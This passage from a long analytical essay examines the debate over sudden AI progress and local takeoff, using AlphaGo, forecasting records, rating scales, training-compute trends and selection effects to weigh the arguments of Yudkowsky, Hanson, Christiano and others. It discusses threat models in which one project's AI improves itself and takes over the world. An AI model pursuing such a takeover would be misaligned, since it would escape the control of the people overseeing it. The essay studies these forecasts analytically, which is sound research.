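Yudkowsky wrote his March post after AlphaGo's second win over Lee Sedol and published it during the third game. He argued that the match supported his side of the debate on both sudden progress and local takeoff.

Yudkowsky cited the five months between AlphaGo's two matches as evidence that AI could advance suddenly. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky joked that Mars had gone from its first human visitor to overpopulation in five months. He expected something similar to happen later with a more general algorithm, when a company would get an exciting result, add much more research effort and computing power, and have a far more capable system within months. He also expected the jumps to grow as hardware improved, because researchers could immediately apply each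 new insight on more powerful machines.

On local takeoff, Yudkowsky wrote that "one company with a big insight jumped way ahead of everyone else". As far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with any of the companies that sold Go programs and had used few of the refinements in the best open-source ones. Hanson had expected AI companies to trade specialised modules. When Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that no AI company did this, Hanson answered that the AI of the time was terrible and that trade would come as it improved. By 2016 AI was much better, but Yudkowsky saw no sign of this trade.

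That is a reasonable point against Hanson's forecast, but DeepMind still relied heavily on other people's work. Tree search, convolutional networks and the human game records all came from outside the company, and DeepMind didn't have to trade for them because they were public. AlphaGo therefore shows that one company can combine shared ideas much better than its rivals, but not that it can do without them.

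Yudkowsky also argued that human-level ability is a small region that programs pass through quickly. DeepMind had fixed the date of the match in advance, so it would have been a coincidence if AlphaGo had been almost exactly as strong as Lee on that date. Early in the first game, Yudkowsky had written that a 3–2 result, for either player, would surprise him most. The final score of 4–1 fits that expectation but is weak evidence for it. Two equally strong players would produce a score of 4–1 or 5–0 about 38 percent of the time. If one player wins 80 percent of games, the figure is 74 percent, only about twice as high.

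Lee's win in the fourth game led Yudkowsky to add a warning at the top of the post, calling it "at least partially invalidated". He had interpreted AlphaGo's odd-looking moves as play too good for people to understand, but some now looked like plain mistakes. He suggested that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs", and that people might be able to find and exploit a strong program's flaws for longer than he had thought. He wrote that MIRI had not studied such systems in much detail, partly because they arise only if AI improves itself little or not at all. The warning mainly concerns his account of AlphaGo's style, and his claims about DeepMind's lead did not depend on how AlphaGo lost one game.

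### Hanson on modules, firms and nations

Hanson had set out his main objection in July 2014, after reading *Superintelligence*. He found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly every mental task better than people, but doubted that one small project could go within weeks from being weaker than a single person to taking over the world. He defined intelligence as ability averaged over many mental tasks. He thought a system that does well at many different tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so a project would need much better versions of nearly all of them to outdo everyone else.

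The effect of a single insight then depends on how many modules there are. Suppose a system's overall ability is the average of its modules' abilities, which are all equal at first, and an insight doubles the ability of one module. The average rises by 10 percent if there are ten modules, but by only 0.1 percent if there are a thousand.

Hanson argued that feedback would not let a small project pull far ahead. Better software may help people write still better software, but it helps the rest of the world nearly as much as it helps the project. The project could keep its discoveries secret, but it would then give up the income from selling them. Hanson compared the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 imagining that a blacksmith could forge "industry" and wave it about in a city square. In his years in AI research, he had never seen one reasonable choice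 of architecture do enormously better than another, though he had left the field before the rise of deep learning.

In March 2016 Hanson answered Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo by distinguishing firms from nations. A small team working in secret can greatly improve one of its firm's products, and occasionally a single innovation makes a big difference, so gains of this kind are lumpy. A nation combines the work of a great many teams, so individual innovations matter much less and growth is steadier. Hanson compared a Go program to an ordinary product because its abilities are narrow. He thought general AI would be more like a nation because it would have to be competent at nearly every mental task that matters to an economy. AlphaGo could therefore be a large jump by a small team without being an outlier among software products. That month the computer scientist Littman (2016), in *Why a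 Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, also called the victory impressive but relatively narrow.

According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), its staff told Hanson in April that they thought a few insights were unlikely to improve performance on many tasks directly. They found it more plausible that a few insights could let an AI *learn* very quickly how to improve at many tasks. The finished system might then be as complicated as Hanson expected, but a small set of learning algorithms would have produced the complexity. This is a serious difficulty for the argument from modules, because a finished system can have many parts even if its makers needed only a few ideas. AlphaGo's networks contained a great deal of Go knowledge that nobody had written by hand. But a program can practise Go easily and gets a clear result at the end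 of each game, while many economically important tasks offer neither advantage.

### A request for data, and a grant

Hanson's distinction between products and economies makes his view hard to test, because if every narrow success is an ordinary lump, hardly any result short of general AI could count against it. He recognised that he should say what would change his mind, and asked his opponents to build a formal dataset of software projects and innovations. If some group of AI programs were clearly lumpier, more general and broader in economic scope than the rest, one could use the statistics to estimate the chance of local takeoff. He thought local takeoff was possible but had received more attention than it deserved.

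A commenter on his post described a small piece of such a dataset. The program that beat the best human players at Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers, had gained about 400 rating points over the previous year. Two changes added around 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35 each, and many smaller ones added the rest. By contrast, adding the policy network to a version of AlphaGo with no networks raised its rating by 959 points. Two programs are too few to estimate a distribution, and how much a component seems to add depends on which others are already present. But the comparison shows that researchers could have measured lumpiness from records that developers were already keeping.

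In June 2016 Open Philanthropy gave Hanson a three-year grant to study future AI scenarios. George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, which contains his proposal, gives a budget of $264,525. Open Philanthropy added $12,910 in July 2017 to cover the higher cost of releasing him from teaching, bringing the total to $277,435, according to its *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios*.

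The grant did not pay for the test Hanson had requested. He had written the proposal in May 2015, before AlphaGo, for another funder, the Future of Life Institute. He planned to collect existing models of software costs and programmer productivity in the first year, apply them to AI systems close to human level in the second, and prepare the results for a wider audience in the third. He proposed to *assume* that AI would come from a steady accumulation of software tools, with no single group in control, and to work out the consequences. Open Philanthropy did not consider this necessarily the most likely path. Its main worry was that the scenario might prove very unlikely for reasons that could have been foreseen, for example because advanced AI differs greatly from other software. It funded the work because it wanted careful analysis of many scenarios, so the grant is not evidence that it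 had accepted Hanson's side of the argument.

### Brundage on effort and the narrow human range

Brundage thought the right comparison should "at least slightly decrease" people's estimate of how sudden AlphaGo was. Besides its computing power and large staff, DeepMind had drawn on its researchers' knowledge of Go. David Silver and Aja Huang had long experience with computer Go, which informed the design of the networks and the order of the training stages. Brundage would have found it more significant if DeepMind had applied its existing Atari player to Go unchanged and got the same result.

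Allowing for these inputs makes AlphaGo less surprising, but it does not make such events less likely in future. If a large company can produce several years' worth of progress by deciding to spend heavily on a problem, people who follow only the earlier trend will still get little warning. Brundage accepted this, and thought AlphaGo showed that existing methods could go a long way with more hardware and data, and that "human-level" is not a natural stopping point.

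Brundage agreed with Yudkowsky that the range of human skill is fairly narrow. Yudkowsky joked that programs had been as good as the best human Go players for "a week in late January". Extra hardware alone had taken AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. Brundage suggested that if DeepMind had begun the project ten or twenty years later, the same algorithms might have gone from amateur to superhuman strength in one step. Ten or twenty years earlier, they would probably not have produced a superhuman player. Atari programs had been close to human level only around 2014 and 2015, and by early 2016 their average score was about six times that of a human tester.

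The history of Go supports them only near the top of the range, since by Grace's later count programs took more than thirty years to cross all of it. The blogger Scott Alexander gave a more dramatic account in an introduction to superintelligence, writing that programs went from never having won a game against a professional to overwhelming world champion in six months. A commenter pointed out that this leaves out the years from 2011 to 2015, when programs were about as good as the strongest amateurs. Zen had reached 5 dan by 2011, and the commenter thought that by 2014 it was a useful training partner even for people preparing to turn professional. Strong amateurs would therefore have seen programs catch up with and overtake them over several years, even though the change would have looked sudden to anyone comparing programs with professionals.

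### How surprised forecasters were

In a discussion published in 2021, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo as a failure by superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. He recalled that they had given it about a 20 percent chance of beating Lee, and he said he had bet in line with their view. Another participant then looked up the forecasts that the public could still see:

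| Source | Event | When | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | A program beats a top player during 2016 | Before the January announcement | About 30% |
| Metaculus | The same | After the announcement | About 90% |
| Metaculus | AlphaGo beats Lee | Before the March match | 64% |
| Good Judgment Open | AlphaGo beats Lee | 8 March | 65% |
| Yudkowsky's memory of superforecasters | AlphaGo beats Lee | Around February | About 20% |

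Yudkowsky answered that both sites are open to anyone, and that he had meant only superforecasters. He thought he was unlikely to have misremembered something he had bet his own money on, and he found one comment by a superforecaster that seemed to match his memory, though one comment can't establish what the group believed. The forecasts on Good Judgment Open had also been fairly stable since early February, so they had not risen just at the last moment.

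Forecasts on the two Metaculus questions suggest that most of the surprise came in January. The announcement raised the forecast probability of a program beating a top player that year from about 30 to 90 percent, a 21-fold increase in the odds. By March, people who had followed the news thought AlphaGo would probably win, so its victory over Lee surprised them only a little. It was a bigger surprise to anyone who still put its chances at 20 percent.

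Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had already hinted at a breakthrough when the question opened, so the January figure of 30 percent may reflect some inside information. But the question covered only 2016, so someone who expected a program to beat the best players within three or four years could consistently have given a low chance. The jump in the forecast shows that the timing surprised people, but not by how many years.

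### AlphaGo Zero and the argument over simple tools

The debate resumed in October 2017, when DeepMind published its self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, cited it as evidence against the idea that accumulated human knowledge protects the world from a rapid takeoff. DeepMind had discarded centuries of Go tactics, simplified the design and got a stronger program. He thought other companies could not easily copy the program because they lacked either Google's special chips or DeepMind's skill in using known ideas.

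Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did". Most of his case for a fast takeoff had concerned AI that improves itself, but Go programs went from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years without that kind of self-improvement.

Yudkowsky also anticipated the reply that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He noted that people had still needed centuries to learn to play it well. But a person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three days of training. The program learned quickly largely because it could practise so much in a short time, and it could do so because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. A program that had to learn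 from medical trials or from running a company would have to wait for real-world results.

Hanson replied within days that AlphaGo Zero was one more of computer science's many simple, general tools that outperform people, like methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He said he had never claimed that all such tools had been found, only that people solve most real problems by combining many tools in complicated ways, so the last tool would not give its inventor control of everything. A commenter who found Hanson's view more convincing listed two discoveries that would favour Yudkowsky: a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, and long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex, for which AlphaGo Zero was a single data point.

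In September 2019 Hanson restated his position in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He readily called AlphaGo "a lump" and agreed that it did not fit a picture in which every team advances at the same steady rate. But he thought computing had produced lumps of that size for seventy years. His most concrete evidence was that citations are distributed similarly in every academic field, with the most-cited papers accounting for a relatively small share of the total. This evidence is indirect, because citations measure a paper's influence on other papers, not how much it improves a system. Hanson said he would be influenced by examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

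He also explained why lumpiness matters for preparation. Suppose that human-level AI is two hundred years away on average. If it arrives in one lump at an unpredictable time, there is a 0.5 percent chance of it every year, starting now, which he agreed would be high enough to justify early work. If it comes from many small advances, it might take 10 percent more or less time than expected, and the chance of it arriving in the next five years is close to zero.

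### Investment and the size of the jump

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo in September 2021. Yudkowsky thought it should have surprised anyone with Christiano's views. Christiano said it had not surprised him much, because very few people had been trying to build strong Go programs. He argued that a well-funded newcomer can make a large advance at once in a neglected field, but that such jumps become rarer as a technology becomes more valuable and more people work on it. He described his disagreement with Yudkowsky as one of "innovation" against "industry". In his view, new inventions start out small and weak, and by the time they have large effects they have become industries that improve predictably.

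During the conversation he also estimated the size of the jump. He began by putting DeepMind about five or six years ahead of schedule, then recalculated using AlphaGo Zero's rating, which was some 3,200 points above that of the best program of 2012. He took the earlier rate of progress to be about 200 points a year:

3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule in 2017

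He attributed at least two of these years to hardware and thought self-play exaggerates differences between very strong programs. His final estimate was still about ten years, which he agreed was "a lot bigger than 5". A gain of that size in one step would meet AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity. But this gain came over two years and several versions of the program, so it is better described as a period of much faster progress than as a single jump. Christiano did not think beating Lee was a big discontinuity in itself.

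Yudkowsky objected that stones are an unusual measure of progress, and that somebody looking back could have picked the measure that made the trend look smooth. Christiano answered that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before anybody knew the result. Yudkowsky's more general objection was that gradual progress in technology need not produce gradual progress in performance. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes one version of this argument, that an AI system with 19 of the 20 insights needed for a later system does not necessarily have 95 percent of the later system's ability. Very few of AlphaGo's components were new, but it still broke the trend in Go.

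Christiano's explanation also assumes that investors recognise an important technology before it has large effects. Yudkowsky doubted this. Stock markets were falling that month over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, and he had read about those troubles weeks earlier. If well-informed traders could react so late, he saw no reason to expect companies to invest in AI early enough to make its progress smooth. Christiano asked for examples, other than nuclear weapons, of technologies that had arrived as abruptly as Yudkowsky expected AI to. He also wanted Yudkowsky either to make specific short-term predictions or to stop treating AlphaGo as evidence for his view. He conceded that if AI's ability to improve AI advanced the way DeepMind's Go programs had, takeoff would be extremely fast.

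Others have since argued about whether general AI could be neglected the way Go was. One commenter thought a funding gap explained AlphaGo's jump and that such gaps would be much smaller for economically useful systems. Another replied that few groups were aiming directly at general AI and that DeepMind was by far the best funded of them. A third suggested that companies might compete to build immediately useful AI while hardly exploring a deeper kind of intelligence that is worth little until it is nearly complete. In that case, a jump like AlphaGo's could still happen in a crowded and well-funded industry.

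### How long the lead lasted

In January 2016 DeepMind published the design of the version that had beaten Fan Hui, and other developers soon used it. In November 2016, 13 months after AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui, a new version of Zen with deep networks played three games without a handicap against Cho Chikun, a veteran Japanese champion, and won one. In May 2018 Facebook released ELF OpenGo, an open-source program based on DeepMind's later methods, which had won all 14 of its games against four leading Korean professionals.

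Rivals therefore needed roughly one to two and a half years to match what AlphaGo had done in its first two matches, even though DeepMind had published its method. That is far longer than the seven-day lead that Yudkowsky had thought might be enough in a fast takeoff. But it is weak evidence of how long a lead in general AI would last. DeepMind published its method because little depended on winning at Go, and its rivals had little reason to hurry for the same reason.

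## What the cases share and where they differ

The cases give very unequal support to the four claims that arguments about takeoff often ran together:

| Case | Jump, in years | Change of slope | One project's large lead | Self-improvement feedback | Knowledge of the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Not measurable | Yes, over millions of years | Yes, one lineage | No | Poor |
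| Economic growth | Not measurable | Yes, over a hundredfold each time | Partly, until others copied | Yes, but mostly steady growth | Poor before modern times |
| Six areas of software | 3–4 in chess and Go | Rarely | Brief | No | Good in chess, mixed elsewhere |
| Nuclear weapons | About 7,000 | Not measured | Yes, until 1949 | No | Rough, but over a thousand years long |
| Superconductors | 140, or 33 on an exponential trend | Yes, 14 times | No | No | Good, from 1911 |
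| Speech recognition, 2011 | 3–7, or about 1 against the best older system | Yes, about 3 times the pace of 2000–2004 | Brief | No | Fair, from 1995, on changing tests |
| Image recognition, 2012 | 3–6 | Yes, nearly 6 times | About a year | No | Two contests |
| AlphaGo, 2015–2016 | 4–7, or up to 15 if progress had slowed | Yes, in later versions | 1 to 2½ years | No | Three decades, with an uncertain recent slowdown |

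Only economic growth involved feedback of the kind Bostrom and Yudkowsky described. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, but this did not make it better at designing Go programs. The AI results of these years therefore give no information about how fast AI might speed up AI research.

The results in speech, images and Go look alike, with a jump equal to a few years of earlier progress followed by faster progress. They are closer to one event observed in three fields than to three independent confirmations. All three teams trained many-layered networks on graphics processors, and Ilya Sutskever worked on both AlexNet and AlphaGo. Still, the fact that one method improved three such different tasks within five years is some evidence that a few broad insights can matter a great deal, the possibility Karnofsky had left open.

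The estimates for AI are also too rough to rank. Chess has one of the best records of any AI task, yet AI Impacts described what appears to be the same jump in the Swedish ratings as a bit over five years of progress on one page and four years on another, so a difference of a year or two between image recognition and Go means very little.

### Smooth or sudden by choice of scale

Chess ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for decades while computers became exponentially faster. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, took this as a sign that exponential growth in the inputs to AI can produce slower growth in performance. Some readers objected that a steady rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in quality. Felten answered them in *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

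He described an alternative rating, "ExpElo", which makes exactly the same predictions. With the usual constants:

ExpElo = 10^(Elo ÷ 400)

Expected score = own ExpElo ÷ (own ExpElo + opponent's ExpElo)

If a chess program gains 50 Elo points a year, its ExpElo grows about 33 percent a year, or nearly 18-fold in a decade. The Elo graph is a straight line and the ExpElo graph curves upward, though both describe the same games. Felten pointed out that this can be done with any measure. The exponential of a steadily rising quantity grows exponentially, and taking the logarithm reverses the change.

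The choice does no harm if people also change the shape of the trend they expect. AlphaGo's lead of 1,211 points over Crazy Stone in October 2015 is a 1,065-fold lead in ExpElo. On an exponential trend, that is still about five years of progress. But suppose someone drew a straight line through thirty years of ExpElo ratings. All the progress of those years had produced one Crazy Stone, and AlphaGo added the equivalent of 1,064 more:

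1,064 × 30 ≈ 32,000 years

Nobody could defend that line, because thirty years of ratings would show the curve bending upward. Image recognition had only two contests before AlexNet, too few to show the shape of a trend, so the choice of scale does create doubt in that case.

Felten thought Elo was the natural scale for chess. Arpad Elo proposed it long before this debate, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. These are good reasons to regard Elo as the normal convention, but they do not show that each 200 points adds the same amount of intelligence. One reader argued that chess results only rank players, so any number attached to the ranking is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but said that image recognition has a clear natural measure in the error rate. The ImageNet contest supports Felten's point less than this suggests,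 because three reasonable ways of using the same error rates make AlexNet three, four or six years early.

Steady progress can also look sudden to people who see only match results. A program that gains 230 rating points a year and is now 460 points weaker than a champion would score about 7 percent against the champion this year, 50 percent in two years and 93 percent in four. Its rating would rise steadily, but people who read about it only when it played champions would see it go from hopeless to nearly unbeatable.

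A scale can also hide a jump when scores are near a ceiling. Felten cited research by Ken Regan suggesting that perfect chess would have a rating of about 3,600. The program Stockfish was then rated about 3,400. If Regan was right, even a perfect program would have gained only 200 points on Stockfish, or four years of progress at the usual rate, so a ten-year discontinuity was no longer possible. Image recognition was in the same position by the end of 2015. A program that made no mistakes would have cut the error by 3.57 percentage points, about a year and a half of progress at the pace before AlexNet.

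Researchers still face this problem. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", meaning how long humans take to do the software tasks that the system completes half the time. Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals therefore does not necessarily mean that ability is rising at a constant rate.

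### The computing power behind the results

Progress can also look sudden because people watch the results and not what went into them. Brundage had raised this possibility about AlphaGo. Two years later, in *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI estimated the computation used to train well-known programs from across the field, and found a 300,000-fold rise from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. The amount had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, then every 3.4 months after that. At the earlier pace, the same rise would have taken about 36 years instead of five.

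People could have worked out much of this at the time, because papers often reported how many chips a team had used and for how long. OpenAI measured computation in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day, and assumed that training uses about a third of a chip's rated speed. For AlexNet:

2 chips × 0.00158 petaflops × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days

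Counting the network's operations directly gives almost the same answer. OpenAI aimed to be right to within a factor of two or three, which is good enough for changes as large as these:

| Program | Public from | Training computation (AlexNet = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 |
| Zeiler and Fergus's improved version | 2013 | About 1 |
| ResNet | December 2015 | About 20 |
| Deep Speech 2 | December 2015 | About 50 |
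| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | January 2016 | Roughly 400–800 |
| Google's neural translation system | September 2016 | About 14,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | About 300,000 |

OpenAI did not give a compute figure for the Fan Hui version of AlphaGo. The figure here uses OpenAI's method, the 50 GPUs and 29 days of training that DeepMind reported, and a chip speed typical of those years. It excludes the compute used to generate the self-play games.

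At the end of 2015, a careful reader who left AlphaGo aside could have found that computation had risen fiftyfold in a little over three years, doubling about every seven months. By the end of 2016, the rise was in the thousands. The translation figure is shaky because OpenAI had to guess how much more data the production system used than the research version, and multiplied its estimate by about 32. But in November 2016 Google researchers also described an automated search for network designs that took roughly 4,000 to 5,000 times AlexNet's computation, which implies a doubling about every four months. Only the last part of the 300,000-fold rise, AlphaGo Zero's, came too late to be seen in 2016.

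The forecasts based on the processing power of the human brain depended instead on the price of computing power. According to *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), that price was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, while the largest training runs were growing tenfold every year. Most of the growth therefore came from using more chips. OpenAI gave the same explanation, saying that researchers kept finding ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

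Computing power does not explain all of the progress. DeepMind's first Atari player, whose generality impressed Yudkowsky, needed about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's computation. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, needed less than Deep Speech 2 had in 2015. OpenAI chose programs for its main series partly because they had used a lot of computation for their time, and the series ends with an exceptionally large one. The series therefore shows how fast the biggest experiments grew, rather than typical ones.

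Whether a jump caused by a surge in spending counts as a discontinuity depends on what one wants to know. AI Impacts' definition ignores the cause of a jump, and its count includes the *Great Eastern*. Under that definition, a jump in a performance record counts even if it happened because someone spent a hundred times more.

The cause of a jump matters a great deal for predicting the next one, because spending has a limit. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including earlier experiments, and that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, the largest experiments would cost $20 billion in around four years, which is about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. The US government could sustain the trend for another year or two by spending 1 percent of GDP. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most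 3.5 to 10 years.

But the same figures show that a private company could have spent about 2,000 times more than DeepMind did on AlphaGo Zero, so in 2016 there was still a lot of room for surprises of this kind.

AI Impacts argued that extra hardware would produce a jump only if the opportunity to use it appeared suddenly. Otherwise, if hardware were a cheap way to get much better AI, developers would already be using huge amounts of it by the time they approached human-level AI. That argument is reasonable for a mature industry, but something close to a sudden opportunity did arise in these years. Few machine-learning researchers used GPUs before 2012. From 2014 to 2016, according to OpenAI, spreading training over more chips brought diminishing returns, until new methods raised the limit. Software ideas made the extra spending worthwhile, so it would be misleading to attribute the result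 to hardware alone.

### Surprises that people notice

AlexNet and AlphaGo became famous because they were surprising. Tests on which scores rose about as expected attracted much less attention, and this affects how much the famous cases can prove. An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are ten unrelated benchmarks. Over a few years, each has a 10 percent chance of a surprising jump if the continuity premise is true and a 30 percent chance if the discontinuity premise is true. The chance of seeing at least one surprise is then:

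Continuity: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

Discontinuity: 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 percent

Someone who learns only that a surprise occurred somewhere should multiply the odds of discontinuity by 97/65, or about 1.5. If they had named a single benchmark in advance and the surprise occurred there, they should multiply the odds by 30/10, or 3. Starting from even odds, the probability of the discontinuity premise would rise to 60 percent in the first case and 75 percent in the second.

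It is better still to know what happened on all ten:

| Surprises among the ten invented benchmarks | Premise favoured |
|---|---|
| None | Continuity, 12 to 1 |
| One | Continuity, 3 to 1 |
| Two | Discontinuity, 1.2 to 1 |
| Three | Discontinuity, 4.6 to 1 |

One surprise in ten benchmarks is just what the continuity premise predicts here. Someone who knows about all ten should therefore become more confident of continuity, though someone who has heard only about the surprise would be right, given what they know, to become less confident.

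AI Impacts reasoned similarly about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself several board games. They argued that even if AlphaZero was a jump in the ability to play many games with one system, a single jump among so many areas of AI research would not make others much more likely. They also wondered whether anyone had tried to improve that measure before.

Nobody can fill in the table for the real cases. Grace's survey came closest to a full count for software and found few large jumps, but it ended in 2013 and missed the change in speech recognition. The calculation also assumes that the benchmarks are unrelated. When one method produces surprises in speech, images and Go, the three surprises are much weaker evidence than 4.6 to 1.

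This is why it matters that Yudkowsky said he had privately named Go as a warning sign beforehand. If Go was the only sign he named, the invented figures give the full ratio of 3 to 1. If he named four and would have counted any of them, the chances of seeing at least one are 34 percent and 76 percent, a ratio of 2.2 to 1.

Readers could not check how many signs he had mentioned, or when. The date matters because two groups had published promising neural networks for Go in December 2014, and a prediction made after that would have been based partly on those early results. He said that Deep Blue and self-driving cars had not been warning signs for him, which suggests that he did not count every famous success, but he said this after the event too.

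Yudkowsky could give his prediction full weight if he remembered it correctly. Everyone else had to allow for the possibility that they had heard of it only because it came true. Many people were speculating about AI in private, and if the surprise had come in translation or robotics, someone who had named that field might have come forward instead. A dated public list of predictions would have removed most of this doubt. In January 2016 he suggested publicly that the next sign might be a jump in computer programming, but he gave no score or deadline that would have made this a proper test.

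### Disagreements about technological history

The invented example assumed how likely a surprise would be under each premise, but people in the real debate disagreed about that. On Christiano's view of neglected fields, for example, AlphaGo was not very improbable even if AI as a whole advanced gradually. If the chance of a surprise under continuity were 25 percent instead of 10, a surprise on a benchmark named in advance would favour discontinuity by only 1.2 to 1. The right figure depends on how often such surprises happen when a technology is developing normally, which DeepMind's ratings don't measure.

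Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that this is typical. They studied the debate over whether advanced AI will transform society and concluded that the two sides disagree mainly about how technology changes over long periods, and much less about AI itself. Expertise in AI is therefore not enough to settle the debate.

One example is a long dispute between Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Modis holds that anything subject to competition eventually meets a limit, so its growth follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. Kurzweil agrees that single technologies do this, but thinks each one gives way to another with a steeper curve, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so the same data can fit both views. Kurzweil has said that they disagree about how long the curves will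 take to level off.

The choice of curve can determine the forecast, because a curve can supply a limit that is not in the data. Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet in the early 2000s and expected use to settle at around 72 percent of the population, a figure he presented as a rough idea. Use in the United States later passed 90 percent.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had the same kind of disagreement over reference classes, and each then found AlphaGo consistent with what he already thought. Expert surveys may not avoid this problem either. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of the respondents whose forecasts Bostrom used already believed in accelerating technological change, in which case the survey results would partly reflect that belief. This is plausible, since most respondents had attended conferences on related subjects, but nobody asked them whether they held it.

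Their account fits the arguments about takeoff better than the arguments about particular scores. Once programs had reached an error rate of 5.9 percent in transcribing conversation, people could not still claim that the rate would never fall below 20 percent, whatever they believed about technological history. People can also test a view of that history, at least in part, by counting jumps in many technologies, as AI Impacts did.

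### Apparent breaks in trend in 2026

Recent results raise the same problems of scale, hidden inputs and selection. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted a fixed sample of the company's code after their first stage of training. The models' loss, which measures prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the factor is between four and ten depending on how one fits the trend, and two broad indexes of AI capability show no matching break. A forum post, *gw's Shortform* (2026), suggests that OpenAI had fixed its training problems and then applied two years of ordinary research at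 once, along with previously unused computing power. In mathematics, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reported that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and called this unprecedented in the history of science. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the total as well as the successes for one large batch: OpenAI's model fully or partly solved 372 of about 4,000 problems. All these results are evidence about which premise came true, but they can't show which one people had better reason to believe in 2016, when none of these results existed.
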